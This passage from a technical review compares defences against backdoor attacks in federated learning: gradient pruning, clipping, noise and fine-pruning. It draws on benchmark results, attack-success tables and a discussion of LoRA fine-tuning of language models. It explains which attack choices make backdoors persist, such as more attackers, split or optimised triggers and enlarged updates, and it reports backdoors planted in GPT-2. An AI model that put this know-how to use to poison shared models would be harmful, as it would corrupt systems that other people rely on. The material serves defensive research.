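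The same study has clearer figures for noise. It measures a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds after the attack that backdoor accuracy stays above 50%. In every test, the server clipped updates at the smallest bound that didn't hinder training. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, too little to harm the main task, cut the new backdoor's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41 and an ordinary backdoor's from 17 to 13. Zhang and colleagues give no lifespan under SparseFed, so these figures don't show whether pruning or noise works better.

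Other researchers have had less success with this attack. *BackFed* reports that the attack's effectiveness depends on whether the malicious clients share the same training data, and notes that the original experiments used one dataset both to train and to test the backdoor. In *SoK*, a review with its own experiments on backdoors planted by several clients, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) found that their adaptation of the attack did worse than a plain single attacker, though they warn that it may be weaker than the tuned original. SparseFed's partial failure on Reddit therefore needs independent replication before it is given much weight.

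### What BackFed runs

*BackFed* is a benchmark suite that puts published attacks and defences into one code base with common settings. It has 14 attacks, seven that poison data and seven that manipulate the model or its training. Its 17 defences are nine alternatives to plain averaging, six methods for detecting suspicious updates, one method that acts after averaging and one that clients apply. The defences include clipping, weak differential privacy, Krum, the trimmed mean and RLR. None of the named defences prunes gradients, and SparseFed isn't among them.

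In the CIFAR-10 tests, the server picked ten of 100 clients at random each round, and a tenth of all clients were malicious. Attackers poisoned 20 of every 64 images they trained on. The attack began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds of honest training. On FEMNIST, the server picked 30 of 3,550 clients per round. The table gives average backdoor accuracy (%) over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

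| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, clipping | FEMNIST, no defence | FEMNIST, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 58.2 | 48.9 | 65.2 | 66.9 |
| Trigger split among attackers | 37.8 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rare inputs | 46.6 | 46.8 | 91.6 | 93.8 |
| A3FL | 96.9 | 90.0 | 60.1 | 64.7 |
| IBA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 98.0 |

Clipping clearly helped against only one of these attacks, shortening the life of the fixed trigger on CIFAR-10 from 263 rounds to 127. Against attackers who took part in a single round with enlarged updates, it reduced backdoor accuracy from 99.4% to zero on CIFAR-10 and from 87.6% to 0.5% on the handwritten characters. One would expect this difference, since clipping limits the length of updates. Clipping can therefore look excellent or useless in a pruning study, depending on the attack schedule chosen.

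The A3FL and IBA attacks adjust the trigger to the current model. On CIFAR-10, such a trigger reached an attack success rate of up to 60% before any poisoning, because it exploited weaknesses already present in an honestly trained model. A defence that acts only on malicious updates cannot remove this part of the success rate. A pruning study that uses an optimised trigger should therefore report how well the trigger works on a clean model.

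Without an attack, main-task accuracy was 74.8% with plain averaging and 73.3% with clipping. The table doesn't name its dataset, but 74.8% is close to the 74.0% that the benchmark's ResNet-18 reached on CIFAR-10. RLR, which held the fixed trigger's backdoor accuracy on FEMNIST to 0.2%, had a main-task accuracy of only 27.9%. *BackFed* reports no results for weak differential privacy, so it has no data on the effect of adding noise. It gives the clipping bound only in the published code and reports no results for a tighter one.

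### Settings that differ from paper to paper

*BackFed* was built because earlier studies used such different settings that their results couldn't be compared. The studies differ in the number of attackers, how much data each attacker poisons and how much the data vary between clients. Some include an attacker in every round, some at fixed intervals and others in only one round. Even the undefended baseline varies, because some studies weight clients by the size of their data and others weight them equally.

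*BackFed* also lists programming errors. Most implementations add the trigger after rescaling the image, although a real attacker would have to add it before. The original A3FL code allowed pixel values that no real image could have, and the attack became much less effective once the benchmark's developers corrected this. An error in another attack's code made a defence worse at detecting malicious updates. Such errors can make a defence look better or worse than it is.

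In *BackFed*'s tests with a fixed trigger, a larger server step size made the model learn the backdoor faster but also forget it faster after the attack. This complicates tests of pruning in particular, because keeping fewer entries also changes how far the model moves in each round. A fair test would retune the step size for each k.

### More attackers or a better trigger?

In a distributed backdoor attack, each malicious client trains on a different piece of the trigger. Earlier work found this stronger than a single attacker using the whole trigger, but the distributed attacks also had more attackers, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of splitting the trigger. Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and found none that compared split and whole triggers with the same attackers.

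They ran 875 simulations to separate the effects. Most had 100 clients and either one or four attackers, with the server picking ten clients per round. The paired runs used the same clients, data and selection order.

| Factor | Comparison | Change in backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Four or 14 instead of one, whole trigger | 7.5 to 83.4 points higher |
| Splitting | Pieces instead of the whole trigger, same attackers, equal tuning | Between 16.5 points lower and 18.5 higher |
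| Overlap | Overlapping instead of separate pieces, CIFAR-10, 100 rounds after the attack | 10 to 14 points higher |
| Layout | Split instead of whole trigger, CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, 100 rounds after the attack | 9.6 points lower with pieces close together, 16.6 higher with pieces in the corners |
| Local training | Split instead of whole trigger, small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Up to 56.1 points lower with two passes over the data, 0.8 to 8.7 higher with six |

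Adding attackers increased backdoor accuracy in every repetition of every configuration. More frequent participation had a similar effect. In a test with enlarged updates, one attacker who took part four times came within 6.1 points of four attackers who each took part once. The attack's success depends on how many poisoned updates reach the server, which is uncertain when a paper reports only the share of malicious clients.

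Models trained on pieces of a trigger also responded to single pieces. The most effective piece alone reached a median of 86% of the whole trigger's backdoor accuracy, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. In Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests of neuron pruning, each attacker held a different piece, so a low backdoor accuracy for the complete trigger would not guarantee that every piece had stopped working.

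Lian and colleagues tested clipping with noise, but not gradient pruning. On CIFAR-10, clipping with noise lowered main-task accuracy by less than one point and left backdoor accuracy at 71.5% for the whole trigger and 60.7% for the split one. With the whole trigger on small networks, backdoor accuracy was 66.2% on Fashion-MNIST and only 0.4% on MNIST. These differences between datasets are far larger than many of the gains that pruning papers report over their baselines.

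They also tried fine-pruning on backdoored CIFAR-10 models. Fine-pruning removes inactive neurons and then retrains the network on clean data, in this case 100 images. The backdoors remained, which is independent evidence that model pruning can fail, though it might have worked better with more clean data.

### Which pruning results can be compared

The studies of pruning against backdoors differ in most of the ways that mattered in these benchmarks. In the next table, "under attack" covers studies that report the two accuracies side by side for an attacked model. "Clipping included" means clipping was part of the pruning defence.

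| Study | Setting | Place of pruning | Backdoor | Malicious share | Clipping included | Clipping and noise tuned equally | Main task measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2020 | Vertical | Label holder's gradients | Text feature, pixel trigger | One of two feature holders | No | No, clipping has no figures | Under attack |
| Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2021 | Vertical | Label holder's gradients | Text feature, pixel trigger | One of two feature holders | No | No, noise varied at one clipping bound | Under attack |
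| Zhao and colleagues | Vertical | Label holder's gradients | Nine attacks | A feature holder | No | No, settings fixed across datasets | Under attack |
| Panda and colleagues | Horizontal | Server, after averaging | Scattered wrong labels, misread digits | 1% to 3% | Yes | Clipping tuned, noise not | With and without attack |
| Huang and Yang | Horizontal, no server | Each node, sending and receiving | Rare inputs, optimised trigger | 20% | No | Unclear | Under attack |
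| Wu and colleagues | Horizontal | Finished model | Pixel trigger | 10% or 40% | No | Not in the main results | Under attack |
| Huang and colleagues | Horizontal | Model, during and after training | Plus-shaped trigger | 10% | In one extra test | Not in the main results | Under attack |
| Lee and colleagues | Horizontal | Clients' models, at the server | Coloured square | 25% | No | Not in the main results | Under attack |

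The experiments by Jin and by Shome and Eiers are left out because they involved no backdoors. None of the remaining experiments tests ordinary client-side top-k pruning against a backdoor.

Results can't be carried over between the vertical and horizontal settings, because pruning hides information from the attacker in the vertical setting and restricts changes to the shared model in the horizontal one. The table also can't be used to rank SparseFed against Huang and Yang's frequency pruning. Huang and Yang's attackers made up about ten times as large a share of clients and planted different backdoors, and only SparseFed clipped the updates. In Lian and colleagues' experiments, going from one attacker to four raised backdoor accuracy by tens of points, so a difference of ten or twenty points between these two defences could come entirely from the attackers.

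There is also no common test for gradient pruning and model pruning. SparseFed's 2.86% on FEMNIST can't be compared directly with Wu and colleagues' 1.9% on Fashion-MNIST, because the first comes from a test with digits that the model misreads and the second from a test with a single altered pixel. None of the model-pruning studies includes SparseFed in its main comparison.

The horizontal studies don't show how pruning compares with well-tuned noise. Panda and colleagues tried seven values of k, from 1,000 to 400,000, and four clipping bounds, but report results for only one level of noise. Their comparison of pruning with clipping is better founded, because they tested both against the same attack on the same model.

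Utility figures also need careful comparison, because an attack can itself lower main-task accuracy. In an undefended CIFAR-10 model, 100 attackers who planted 500 wrong labels lowered it from 90.0% to 78.0%, according to Panda and colleagues. With ten attackers, it was 83.3%. A defence that blocks such an attack may therefore appear to improve the model, even though it lowers accuracy when nobody attacks. For this reason, Lockdown's 90.1% under attack and SparseFed's 87.0% without one don't show which defence lowers accuracy less. An operator most needs the figure without an attack, since it reflects the accuracy lost by running the defence every day.

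Comparisons within one study are the most reliable, such as SparseFed against clipping alone with the same order of operations. Even then, the result applies only to the attack used.

### Language models and federated fine-tuning

No published study appears to have tested gradient pruning against backdoors in the federated fine-tuning of large language models. The closest results are two tests of SparseFed on Reddit data, both with LSTMs, and SparseFed didn't fully stop the backdoor in either.

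Zhang and colleagues also planted backdoors in GPT-2, an early transformer language model, but the only defence they report for it is clipping. They found GPT-2 easier to backdoor than the models in their other tasks, and the backdoor lasted longer than in the LSTM. They suggest that backdoors are harder to remove from larger models. The comparison with the LSTM isn't exact, because the attack on GPT-2 began at the start of federated training and the attack on the LSTM began after 2,000 rounds.

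*BackFed* tested an LSTM on Reddit data and a compact transformer, ALBERT, on tweet classification. Attackers who enlarged their updates kept backdoor accuracy above 95% during the attack and for 200 rounds afterwards. These tests show that the threat applies to language tasks, but not whether pruning defends against it.

Recent work on larger models uses other defences. *ProtegoFed* (2026) deals with federated instruction tuning, in which clients jointly train a language model to follow instructions. It targets the poisoned examples in the clients' data instead of pruning their updates. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) includes pruning as a baseline for removing backdoors from language models, but it prunes weights rather than gradients. It sets the smaller half of the trained add-on parameters, about 0.15% of all the model's parameters, to zero.

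Both papers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains two small matrices, B and A, for each weight matrix W it adapts. The model then uses

W + BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and B and A have rank 8, B and A together hold 65,536 parameters, while W holds about 16.8 million, so clients in federated fine-tuning usually exchange only B and A.

Pruning works differently here, because each entry of B affects a whole row of the product. For example, let B be a column with entries 1 and 0, and let A be the row (2, 3). The product has rows (2, 3) and (0, 0). Changing the second entry of B to 1 turns the second row into (2, 3), so one changed parameter alters two weights. At the larger size, it can alter 4,096. A server that kept 66 entries, about a tenth of a per cent, could still change up to roughly 270,000 weights of the adapted matrix. SparseFed's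 limit on how many parameters change per round would therefore constrain the model's behaviour much less.

With so few trainable parameters, the backdoor and the main task may also have to share more of them, which would make pruning less effective. Fewer parameters also mean less total noise for a given amount per parameter, so adding noise could compare better with pruning than it did on ResNet9. A useful first experiment would compare tuned clipping, noise and server-side top-k on the same LoRA fine-tuning task, with and without attackers who know which defence is in use.
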